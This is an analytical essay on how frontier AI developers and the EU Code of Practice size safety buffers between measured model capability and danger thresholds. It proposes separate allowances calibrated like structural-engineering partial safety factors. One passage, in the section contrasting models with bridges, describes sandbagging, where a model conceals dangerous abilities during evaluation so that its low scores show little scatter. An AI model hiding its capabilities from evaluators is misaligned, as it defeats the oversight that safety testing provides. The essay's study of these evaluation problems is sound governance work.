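# Splitting AI Dangerous-Capability Buffers into Separate Calibrated Allowances

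## What capability buffers cover and how they have been set

A capability buffer is the distance a developer keeps between what an AI model can do in tests and the level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models, began writing such buffers into public policies in 2023. Under these policies, a company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for signs of it, and promises that if a model develops that ability, the company will tighten security, restrict release, or stop training until its safeguards are strong enough. By August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a detailed policy of this kind, and sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul to test their models for severe risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024)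 by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Companies mostly define these thresholds in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Nobody can test for this directly, because that would mean giving such people a model and seeing whether they ended up with a weapon. Evaluators instead use indirect tests, such as question sets, simulated attacks, and computer tasks that would take a human expert an afternoon. They choose a warning score on these tests and try to set it low enough that a model reaches it while still some way short of the capability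 threshold. The remaining distance to the threshold is the buffer, which several documents call a safety margin.

Developers have so far used a single buffer to cover everything that might be wrong with a test result. That buffer could instead be divided into four allowances, each sized from data and reserved for one source of error or change: capability growth between assessments, elicitation shortfall, post-release enhancement and benchmark noise. No published framework appears to do all of this, though company policies and a European code of practice name the parts separately, usually without numbers.

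### Four ways a low score can mislead

A model that tests below a threshold may already be above it, or it may be below it and cross it a few months later.

Poor elicitation can cause evaluators to miss that a model has already crossed a dangerous-capability threshold on test day. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (brief extra training on chosen examples) and computing effort that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Elicitation shortfall is the gap between the capability they brought out and the most that anyone could have brought out on the same date. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list adequate elicitation among the assumptions on which safety testing rests,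 and argue that developers cannot currently justify many of those assumptions well.

An evaluation can also miss a dangerous capability because of benchmark noise, the random error in a score that comes from the sample of tasks, run-to-run variation in the model, graders, and the human results used for comparison. For example, a model that is strong in some topics and weak in others can score high or low depending on which tasks are sampled. Noise can raise or lower a score, while elicitation shortfall can only lower it, because nobody can elicit more capability than the model has. This difference matters when sizing the allowance for each.

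Even if a model really is below the threshold when evaluators test it, the developer will go on training it or train a successor, and won't repeat the full assessment for months. Growth between assessments is the capability that newly trained or further trained models gain in the meantime, and the buffer leaves room for it.

Post-release enhancement also takes time to appear, but it needs no new model. It is the gain in what a released model can do when people later give it better tools, prompts or scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it plan, call programs and check its own work), or lightly fine-tune it.

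If all of these could go on a single scale, the developer's aim would be simple to write down. Let *M* be the measured capability, *T* the threshold, and *G*, *E*, *P* and *N* the growth, elicitation shortfall, post-release enhancement and noise that might separate the measurement from the truth at the moment of greatest danger. The developer wants

$$M + G + E + P + N < T$$

and the buffer is *T* − *M*, the room into which the four terms have to fit. Adding them up like this assumes that they share a unit, that they don't overlap, and that somebody can put a figure on each. All three assumptions are open to dispute.

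### Effective compute and time horizon

Companies chose compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as the unit for these buffers. Raw compute leaves out improvements in algorithms, which produce more capable models from the same amount of calculation. Effective compute accounts for them by treating a more efficient method as though it were more compute. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training a given model would have taken without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It proposed to estimate this by tracking how capability scales, for example through a model's prediction error on a test set. By 2025, Anthropic defined an increase of *K* in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the baseline model would gain from *K* times the training compute. The company called measuring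 effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the concept.

Gains in effective compute multiply, so it helps to count them in doublings. A fourfold gain is two doublings, and a sixfold gain is about 2.6.

The other common scale is the time horizon, which METR did most to popularise. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The company policies used a similar measure rather than the time horizon itself. Anthropic's 2023 and 2025 documents both treat the ability to do tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours as a marker of worrying autonomy.

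### Anthropic: a sixfold buffer, and then none

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, contains the clearest numerical buffer that any developer has published. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic judged its models at the time to be ASL-2, so the next threshold was ASL-3. It committed to testing for the next level "after every 4x jump in effective compute", including in the middle of a training run if necessary, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic wrote, "We have aimed to set the size of our safety buffer to 6x", reasoning that training could continue safely during evaluations because the buffer was larger than the 4x testing interval.

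The alarm sits at one sixth of the threshold in effective compute. A model that scores just below the alarm is next tested after a fourfold gain, when it is at about two thirds of the threshold. The remaining factor of 1.5, a little over half a doubling, covers training that continues during testing. Growth between assessments and during testing therefore uses up the entire buffer, leaving nothing for elicitation shortfall, post-release enhancement or noise.

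But Anthropic also relied on the same sixfold margin for other purposes. It used the margin when testing partly trained models, which may do worse than finished ones because their fine-tuning is incomplete. It also expected that, because of the buffer, it would seldom need to withdraw a deployed model if evaluators discovered they had under-elicited it. For higher safety levels, it raised the possibility of a more conservative buffer to allow for the pace of progress in post-training and elicitation techniques, which suggests that the sixfold figure made no specific allowance for that progress.

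The definition of the ASL-3 threshold provided part of the buffer. A model counted as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous ability either immediately or after additional post-training work that cost less than 1% of the total training cost and used the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. The definition therefore covered inexpensive improvements that already existed, but not ones invented later.

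Noise gets no mention, although the test for autonomous ability shows how much it could matter. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and set the alarm at half the tasks. It described the 50% figure as its way of implementing the safety buffer, but nothing in the policy connects half the tasks with a factor of six in compute. Now take a model that succeeds on exactly one try in ten at each of the five sample tasks in the policy, and treat the tries as independent. It has about a 65% chance of passing any given task, and about a 77% chance of passing the three it needs to set off the alarm. Test four identical copies of this model and, on average, one of them slips through. (Anthropic presented the five tasks as placeholders, and a longer list would steady the result.)

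To set a test that triggers a factor of six early, evaluators would have to know what a model with six times the effective compute could do, and that model does not exist yet. Anthropic ran into this problem within a year. In a review dated 15 October 2024 and kept on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported that its evaluations in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It explained that techniques at the time could not give confident predictions of a buffer, so its staff had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because capability was rising smoothly with scale, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

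In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling, where evaluators take many answers and keep the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step. It also admitted that it had finished the most recent round three days after the three-month deadline, and said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation. In response, it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is a sensible trade between two of the four sources, since a longer interval should shrink the elicitation shortfall but also gives growth twice as long to accumulate. With one undivided buffer, nobody has to state whether the smaller shortfall outweighs the additional growth.

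Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 14 May 2025, kept a fourfold figure and dropped the sixfold one. It requires a comprehensive assessment of any model that is "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo such an assessment. A model meets that description if it shows a gain of 4x or more in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, or if six months' worth of "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" has accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second criterion because it did not yet have a more precise measure of how much such improvements add.

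These numbers determine when to test, but not how far below the threshold a model must be to pass. To pass a model, Anthropic's staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A footnote adds "headroom" in case a customer modifies the model through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or someone steals it, in the months after testing. This headroom is an allowance for post-release enhancement, but the footnote does not specify its size. Anthropic wrote there that estimating these future effects was very difficult given the state of research. Its staff also had to make what the company called informal forecasts of how much elicitation techniques and test results would improve before the next round of testing.

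Two further provisions substituted for a numerical buffer. If a model fell just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold gain. If staff could not make the case that the model was far enough below the threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and moved away from preset numbers like these, towards published risk reports.

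### Google DeepMind: from 6x to an alert threshold

Google DeepMind published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and uses "early warning evaluations" with a pass condition that flags when a model may reach a CCL before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate" its models "every 6x in effective compute" and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* that an aim is not a commitment.

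DeepMind set out its buffer in a footnote, saying it would design its early warning evaluations so that it was confident a model would trigger them before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the Critical Capability Level (CCL). This buffer equals the interval between tests, so a model that just misses the alarm at one sixth of the CCL's effective compute reaches the CCL as its next test comes due, with no slack for the weeks that testing takes. Anthropic had left a factor of 1.5 for testing.

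The "or" in the footnote is also a problem. A team could raise a model's effective compute fivefold and spend two months fine-tuning it without reaching either limit. No test would be due, even though the two gains together may exceed what either limit allows for. DeepMind gave no way to convert between the factor of six in effective compute and the three months of fine-tuning.

Much as Anthropic had, DeepMind included later enhancement in its definition of a model's capabilities, which covers those that would result from "any reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. It mentions elicitation only under future work, as something the company was equipping its evaluators to do better.

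Google DeepMind has since published versions 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025) and 3.1 (17 April 2026). Version 2.0 replaced the 6x and three-month figures with an "alert threshold" on the early warning evaluations, and it no longer stated the size of the buffer. Under this version, the company may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that the safety buffer is no longer adequate. With version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) described wider assessments that build on the early-warning tests and end in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

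Version 3.1 keeps alert thresholds and makes two additions, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post by a staff member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance. The first is a "material capability change assessment", which helps the company decide whether a new version of a model has gained meaningful abilities. The second is a set of Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the CCLs and are easy to confuse with a buffer. They mark a lesser degree of harm than CCLs do ("significant" rather than "severe") and call for lesser safeguards, while an alert threshold marks only how close a model is to a CCL.

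In practice, the buffer is now treated as either adequate or not. According to the policy archive ConductAtlas's summary of the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google considers the safety buffer acceptable for any model that stays below the alert threshold for a CCL. Readers learn that a margin exists and that Google thinks it is large enough.

### OpenAI: a test interval without a buffer

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023. The framework called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, the shortest compute interval of the three companies, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI did not add an effective-compute buffer to that interval. It focused on elicitation, and proposed testing versions of a model fine-tuned for the particular misuse in question, without safeguards, to approximate the worst known case.

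The second version, of April 2025, drops the twofold trigger. OpenAI instead calls for testing new frontier models, and updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It is more open than its rivals about the limits of elicitation. It treats any single round as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, since scaffolds and techniques keep improving, and commits to considering that uncertainty when it judges a model. It does not state how large the uncertainty is or how many test points to allow for it.

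### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The closest thing to a public rule on buffers is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, dated 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the Code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

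Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, use the term "systemic risk tiers" for what companies call thresholds. Signatories must define the tiers in terms of model capabilities, must make them measurable, and must include at least one that the model has not reached. Under Measure 4.1 they then decide whether each risk is acceptable by applying their criteria with "a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk", and it must take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" under three headings:

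- the sources of risk, with the example of "capability improvements after the time of assessment";
- the assessments themselves, with the example of "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments";
- the effectiveness of safeguards, with the example of "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

The Code's margin clearly covers two of the four sources and arguably all four. The phrase "capability improvements after the time of assessment" is broad enough to include both growth between assessments and post-release enhancement, without distinguishing them. The Code mentions under-elicitation separately, and noise would have to fall under the general word "uncertainties". The margin also covers the failure of mitigations, which matters once a model has a dangerous ability and only safeguards stand in the way of harm. A margin on capability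 cannot cover that failure, so the Code's margin is in that sense wider than a capability buffer.

The parenthetical phrase about historical accuracy deserves more attention. A developer could size an allowance from a record of how far earlier assessments missed, but none of the company frameworks calls for such a record.

Measure 7.2 requires a signatory to send the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules, a report before placing a model on the market. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated", and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Signatories must also estimate when they expect to exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and may give the estimate as a probability distribution (Measure 1.1). They must run lighter tests at trigger points they define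 by time, training compute, inference compute (the calculation a model uses when it answers) or other markers (Measure 1.2), and describe the techniques they intend to use to develop the model over the next six months (Measure 7.3). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's Appendix 3.2 as requiring state-of-the-art elicitation methods that match what a potential misuser could manage.

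A signatory could satisfy Measure 4.1 with either one overall margin and a paragraph of reasoning or four allowances and a table. The measure does not specify the margin's size, its unit or how to set it.

### Which sources have a size

The table shows how each document deals with the four sources. "Named" means the drafters identify the source as something to allow for, whatever word they use.

| Document | Growth between assessments | Elicitation shortfall | Post-release enhancement | Benchmark noise |
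|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Test every 4x or three months; buffer of 6x | Named, no size | Named; threshold includes known techniques under 1% of training cost | Not named |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Test at 4x or six months; no buffer size | Named, no size | Named as "headroom", no size | Not named |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Test every 6x or three months; buffer of the same size | Named as future work | Threshold includes "reasonably foreseeable" gains, no size | Not named |
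| Google DeepMind, since February 2025 | Adjustable alert threshold, no size | Named, no size | No size | No size |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Test at more than 2x; no buffer size | Named, no size | No size | No size |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed interval in compute | Named, no size | Named, no size | No size |
| Samwald and colleagues, July 2025 | Named, no size | Named, no size | Covered by the wording on later improvements, no size | Implied by "uncertainties", no size |

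Developers have published numerical buffers only for growth between assessments. Two companies did so, Anthropic in 2023 and DeepMind in 2024, and neither derived its number from a measured rate of growth. Anthropic chose a sixfold buffer because it had set a fourfold testing interval and wanted the buffer to be larger, while DeepMind used sixfold for both. The 1% in Anthropic's first policy is a limit on what an attacker might spend, and the policy doesn't specify how much capability that money would buy.

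## The case for separate allowances, and the precedent of structural design codes

The strongest reason to split a capability buffer is that people can count an undivided one toward two purposes without noticing. Growth between tests used up the whole sixfold buffer (about 2.6 doublings) in Anthropic's first policy, yet the company also expected that buffer to cover under-elicitation. If evaluators had missed one doubling of effective compute, a model that scored just under the alarm, at one sixth of the threshold, would really have been at one third. A further sixfold increase before the next round of tests finished would then have taken it to twice the threshold. If Anthropic had listed 2.6 doublings for growth and one for elicitation separately, the total of 3.6 would have clearly exceeded the buffer.

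An undivided buffer is also hard to check. If a model turns out to be more capable than its developer believed, the developer learns that the buffer was too small, but not whether the cause was unexpectedly fast growth or poor prompting. Evaluators can check separate allowances individually, comparing the growth allowance with the gain they measure at the next assessment and the noise allowance with the scatter in repeated tests.

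Under a single buffer, developers also get no benefit from better measurement. A company that doubles the number of tasks in a benchmark reduces its random error, but if nobody knows how much of the buffer covers random error, nobody can say how much smaller the buffer should be, so the company pays for the extra tasks and keeps the same buffer.

A list of the sources of uncertainty, with a rough guess for each, would be enough to catch the same part of the buffer being used to cover two of them. But checking the buffer against data and shrinking it when the data improve require numbers that someone can defend. Structural engineers have worked for decades on how to set such numbers.

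### From one safety factor to several

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Eurocodes reliability basics* explains that older design codes used a single safety coefficient to cover every uncertainty, including lack of knowledge. An engineer might require a beam to be able to carry twice its expected load. That factor of two had to allow for weak steel, heavy snow, sloppy construction and calculation errors, and no one could say how much of it was for each.

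Engineers now mostly use limit-state codes. A limit state is a condition the structure must not reach, such as collapse, and these codes have separate multipliers, called partial safety factors, for loads and for materials. The main European code is EN 1990, which Britain adopted as BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002). Engineers can derive the partial safety factors in a few steps.

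Let *R* be the strength of a structural part and *E* the effect of the load on it. Both vary, with means *μ* and standard deviations *σ*. The part fails if *E* exceeds *R*. If both follow a normal distribution and do not depend on each other, the safety of the part comes down to one number, the reliability index *β*, which is the distance between the two means in units of their combined scatter:

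$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_E}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

A *β* of 3.8 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000.

The index shows that the same safety factor can give very different levels of protection. Suppose two parts each have a safety factor of two, meaning their average strength is twice their average load, and the strength of each varies by 10%. One part holds up a load that varies by only 5%, as the weight of water in a tank might, and the other holds up a snow load that varies by 35%. The first has an index of 4.85 and fails about once in 1.6 million cases, while the second has an index of 2.48 and fails about once in 150. A sixfold capability buffer likewise protects much better in a domain where evaluators measure well than in one where they measure badly.

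To repair this, engineers divide the required distance between strength and load. The sensitivity factor *α* of a variable is its own standard deviation divided by the combined one, so a variable that causes nearly all the scatter has a factor close to 1. With these factors, the requirement that the index be at least *β* becomes

$$\mu_R - \alpha_R\,\beta\,\sigma_R \;\ge\; \mu_E + \alpha_E\,\beta\,\sigma_E$$

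The left side contains the statistics of the strength, and the right side contains those of the load. The two sides are the design values, a deliberately low strength and a deliberately high load. The engineer only has to check that the design strength is at least as large as the design load.

Engineers usually start from a material's characteristic value rather than its mean, because suppliers sell materials by that value. For strength, it is usually the level that 95% of samples exceed, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the mean if strength is normally distributed. The partial safety factor is the characteristic strength divided by the design strength.

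Take a strength with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) of 10%, and use the index of 3.8 and the sensitivity factor of 0.8 that engineers associate with the 2002 code for ordinary buildings. The characteristic value is 1 − 1.645 × 0.10, or 0.836 of the mean. The design value is 1 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 0.10, or 0.696 of the mean. Dividing one by the other gives a factor of 1.20. The same sum for other amounts of scatter gives:

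| Coefficient of variation | Characteristic value (share of mean) | Design value (share of mean) | Partial safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.918 | 0.848 | 1.08 |
| 10% | 0.836 | 0.696 | 1.20 |
| 15% | 0.753 | 0.544 | 1.38 |
| 20% | 0.671 | 0.392 | 1.71 |

An undivided buffer lacks this reward for better measurement. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) builds on the same relationship by defining an improvement factor, the ratio of the partial factors before and after a producer tightens quality control. A producer who cuts the scatter from 10% to 5% lowers the partial factor from 1.20 to 1.08, and the designer may then count on 85% of the mean strength instead of 70%.

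The table also assumes a particular shape for the scatter. If strength follows a lognormal distribution, which rules out negative strengths, the factor for 20% scatter is about 1.32 instead of 1.71. For 10% scatter, it is 1.15 instead of 1.20. The choice of distribution therefore matters most when the scatter is large, and for most AI allowances nobody yet knows either the scatter or its shape.

The separation between strength and load isn't perfect either. Each sensitivity factor depends on the scatter of both variables, so an engineer who gets better data on snow should in principle change the factor for steel as well. Code writers avoid this by fixing the values in advance, at 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for load. The squares of true sensitivity factors add up to 1, while the squares of the fixed values add up to 1.13, so the fixed pair is somewhat cautious in ordinary cases but not cautious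 enough when one variable causes nearly all the scatter. Anyone dividing a capability buffer into four would face the same problem with more variables. Measurement scientists handle it with a table called an uncertainty budget.

The approximation has been good enough, though, for engineers to revise one factor without changing the others. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends a lower factor for the self-weight of materials that vary little and a slightly higher one for wind and snow, and shows that neither change would require recalibrating the codes for individual materials. Engineers could not make both corrections to a single factor, because one lowers it and the other raises it.

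The newer edition of EN 1990 still rests mainly on partial factors, according to *Scope of FprEN 1990*, a summary from the Italian standards body UNI. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes a continuing discussion about the target reliability and load factors for this second generation of codes, so the 3.8 in the example is the 2002 code's value, not a universal constant.

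### Factors that engineers tuned to older buildings

Code committees first set many of the published factors so that new designs would be about as strong as designs under the older codes, which people already accepted. Engineers mostly did not derive the factors from the measured scatter of each variable and a chosen acceptable failure probability. Köhler (2020), in the lecture notes *Calibration*, describes structural standards as simple rules that represent current best practice and treat uncertainty only implicitly, through the partial factors and characteristic values.

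This weakens the precedent as evidence that a profession can build a safety margin from measured parts. The committees knew roughly what the total should be, because many buildings designed with the old factor had stood up, and they divided that total. The failure probability of 1 in 14,000 is also partly a convention for comparing designs and does not come from counting collapses.

Frontier AI has no total buffer backed by experience that developers could divide. Two companies have published sixfold buffers, but neither had a record of models that stayed safe under one. A developer that split the sixfold figure into four factors that multiply to six would be copying the format of a structural code without the safety record used to calibrate it.

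However, the history shows that developers need not wait for good data on every source before splitting the buffer. Engineers split the safety factor first, using judgement where they lacked data, and then spent decades replacing that judgement piece by piece. A developer could do the same, provided it labelled the figures that rest on judgement.

### Who asks AI companies for explicit margins

The most detailed request comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, updated 2026) grades the published policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

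One criterion concerns post-release enhancement. For full marks, a company must document how it builds such enhancements into its tests, state the size of the margin it keeps for those that arrive after testing, or do both. It must justify the margin's size with forecasts based on how fast past enhancements came. The graders add that the margin should depend on the kind of model, because users can often get more out of a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) by paying for more computation.

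No company scored above 50% on this criterion, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. Anthropic got 50%. The graders credited its headroom for stolen or modified models, but objected that it counted only widely accessible techniques and did not explain why it ignored the rest. Google DeepMind, which mentions a safety buffer without explaining it, got 25%. Stelling and colleagues also list the loss of the numerical buffer among the changes that lowered Anthropic's grade since its first policy. Keeping the buffer would have raised its score for escalation procedures.

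The grading scheme already goes part of the way towards separate allowances. It scores elicitation effort, testing frequency and post-release enhancement under separate headings, so a company can do well on one and badly on another. Anthropic, for example, scored 100% for testing frequency. But only the enhancement criterion covers the size of a margin, and none of the capability-testing criteria cover the size of the random error in a score. Multiplying the published weights gives the enhancement criterion 0.75% of the total grade, so ignoring it would hardly change a company's ranking.

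The graders acknowledge that they scored whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a company could earn marks for a stated margin that was far too small. The EU Code of Practice also requires a safety margin but leaves its size and make-up to the company. Developers are therefore under pressure to state and justify margins, but neither SaferAI nor the Code calls for all four allowances.

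### Where a model is unlike a bridge

Partial factors were made for scatter around a stable average, so they suit benchmark noise well but growth in capability rather poorly. Some structural properties do drift, and a technical report by the JRC, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers deterioration, inspection and the reassessment of existing structures. But corrosion is slow, and engineers have watched it for a long time. A released model, unlike a bridge, can quickly become more capable when someone publishes a better way to use it. There is no comparable record of the gains from new tools, and the growth between one model and its successor depends on what the developer decides to train.

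Unlike steel, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model conceals dangerous abilities during evaluation, among the reasons that risk management for AI differs from that in older industries. Repeated tests can't reveal this error, because a model that consistently underperforms gets low scores with little scatter. An allowance sized from the scatter would therefore be small even when the scores are far below the model's true ability.

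Older industries could also learn from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI may be irreversible or global. A developer that waited for a failure before correcting its allowances might not get another chance. It can still learn from smaller errors, such as when a model exceeds its capability forecast but stays well below a threshold.

The most awkward gap concerns *β*, because data alone cannot determine a partial factor. Someone must first choose an acceptable probability of failure. With the same 10% scatter and sensitivity factor, a target index of 2.5 (a failure about once in 160 cases) gives a factor of 1.04, and a target of 5 (about once in 3.5 million) gives 1.39. Stelling and colleagues found no company that expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI comes closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands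 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

In construction, a committee chooses the target and the factors that every builder has to use, whereas AI companies choose their own. A company that sized four allowances from its own data, against a target it had also chosen, would have an incentive to keep each allowance small. Outsiders could check its arithmetic only if it published the measurements, the target and the assumed distributions along with the result.

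## The case for one judged margin or for more frequent testing

Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer after its staff had tried to apply it for a year, so its reasons deserve attention. The company now relies on one overall judgement of how dangerous its models are. Another alternative to measured allowances is to test so often, and monitor released models so closely, that little buffer is needed. Anthropic and the EU Code of Practice also use this approach in part.

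### Anthropic's policy since version 3.0

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and keeps the approach of the February rewrite (version 3.0). In it, Anthropic says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends instead that a developer whose model reaches a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. The policy does not specify a buffer size.

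The strong argument is a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet it if competitors don't. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report and colleagues look for weak points. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks.

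Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues through numbered claims that express likelihood in words, such as that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Its listed limitations include the possibility that those capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. These closely resemble elicitation shortfall and growth between assessments, respectively.

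### Vague thresholds and saturated tests

Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024 because its staff could not yet say with confidence how large a buffer should be. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, saying that predefined tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

By 2026 Anthropic had lost confidence in the thresholds as well, reporting that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

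Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls this gap a "grey zone". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views, he writes that Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model crosses.

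The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard such a line can be to draw. In version 3.0, Anthropic set it at AI compressing two years of past progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1 the company chose the rate of progress. In version 3.4 it added that the threshold has not been crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

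Then, in a filing of 10 November 2026 ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) stating that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company called that assessment uncertain. The four allowances are of little use for a threshold like this, because they correct a model's measured capability, and the company made its decision without a model that had reached the threshold. Allowances could still apply to the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which do concern what a model can do.

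A precise buffer may give false confidence when the threshold it protects is vaguely defined. Suppose evaluators can measure a model's capability to within one doubling of effective compute, while experts are uncertain by two doublings about where the threshold lies. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 doublings. Halving the measurement error would reduce the total only to 2.06, so most of the work of sizing the four allowances would be wasted.

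But uncertainty about the threshold is a reason for a larger buffer, and a developer that judges the whole case at once has to allow for it too. The developer could instead add the two doublings to the list as a fifth allowance. The list would then show that the next month of work should go into defining the threshold rather than into more tests. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with its own approach, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

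### Who checks the judgement

Karnofsky also argues that rigid commitments distort the assessments that trigger them. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, which would have badly hurt the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

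Separate allowances would come under the same pressure, since a company that sets its own has reason to keep them small. However, Anthropic relieved the pressure by removing the implied promise to pause, which is different from merging everything into one judgement. A developer could publish four allowances in a risk report, with no automatic pause, and face no more pressure than Anthropic does now.

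A judgement made inside the company still needs an outside check. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund of the research group GovAI point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is in effect "grading its own homework". But they came to see the new policy more favourably than at first, because they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep.

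Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information a safety researcher would need. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company calls the process an experiment because no well-established organisations do this work.

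Outside review has at least begun. METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for a much stronger check than his company's policy provides. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants the law to require independent testing and to let regulators block releases, and even internal training, when they find the risk unacceptable.

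### When distance made up for poor elicitation

In an October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had missed basic elicitation techniques but wrote that it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. When a critic doubted this, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied in a public discussion. The employee conceded that there had been significant under-elicitation, but argued that the models were so far below the thresholds that they probably would not have crossed them even with better elicitation.

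This argument was reasonable for those models. It only requires an upper limit on the elicitation shortfall. If a model is five doublings below the threshold, and nobody thinks better elicitation could add more than two, evaluators needn't know whether the true shortfall is half a doubling or two. Sizing the allowance would add little to one overall judgement.

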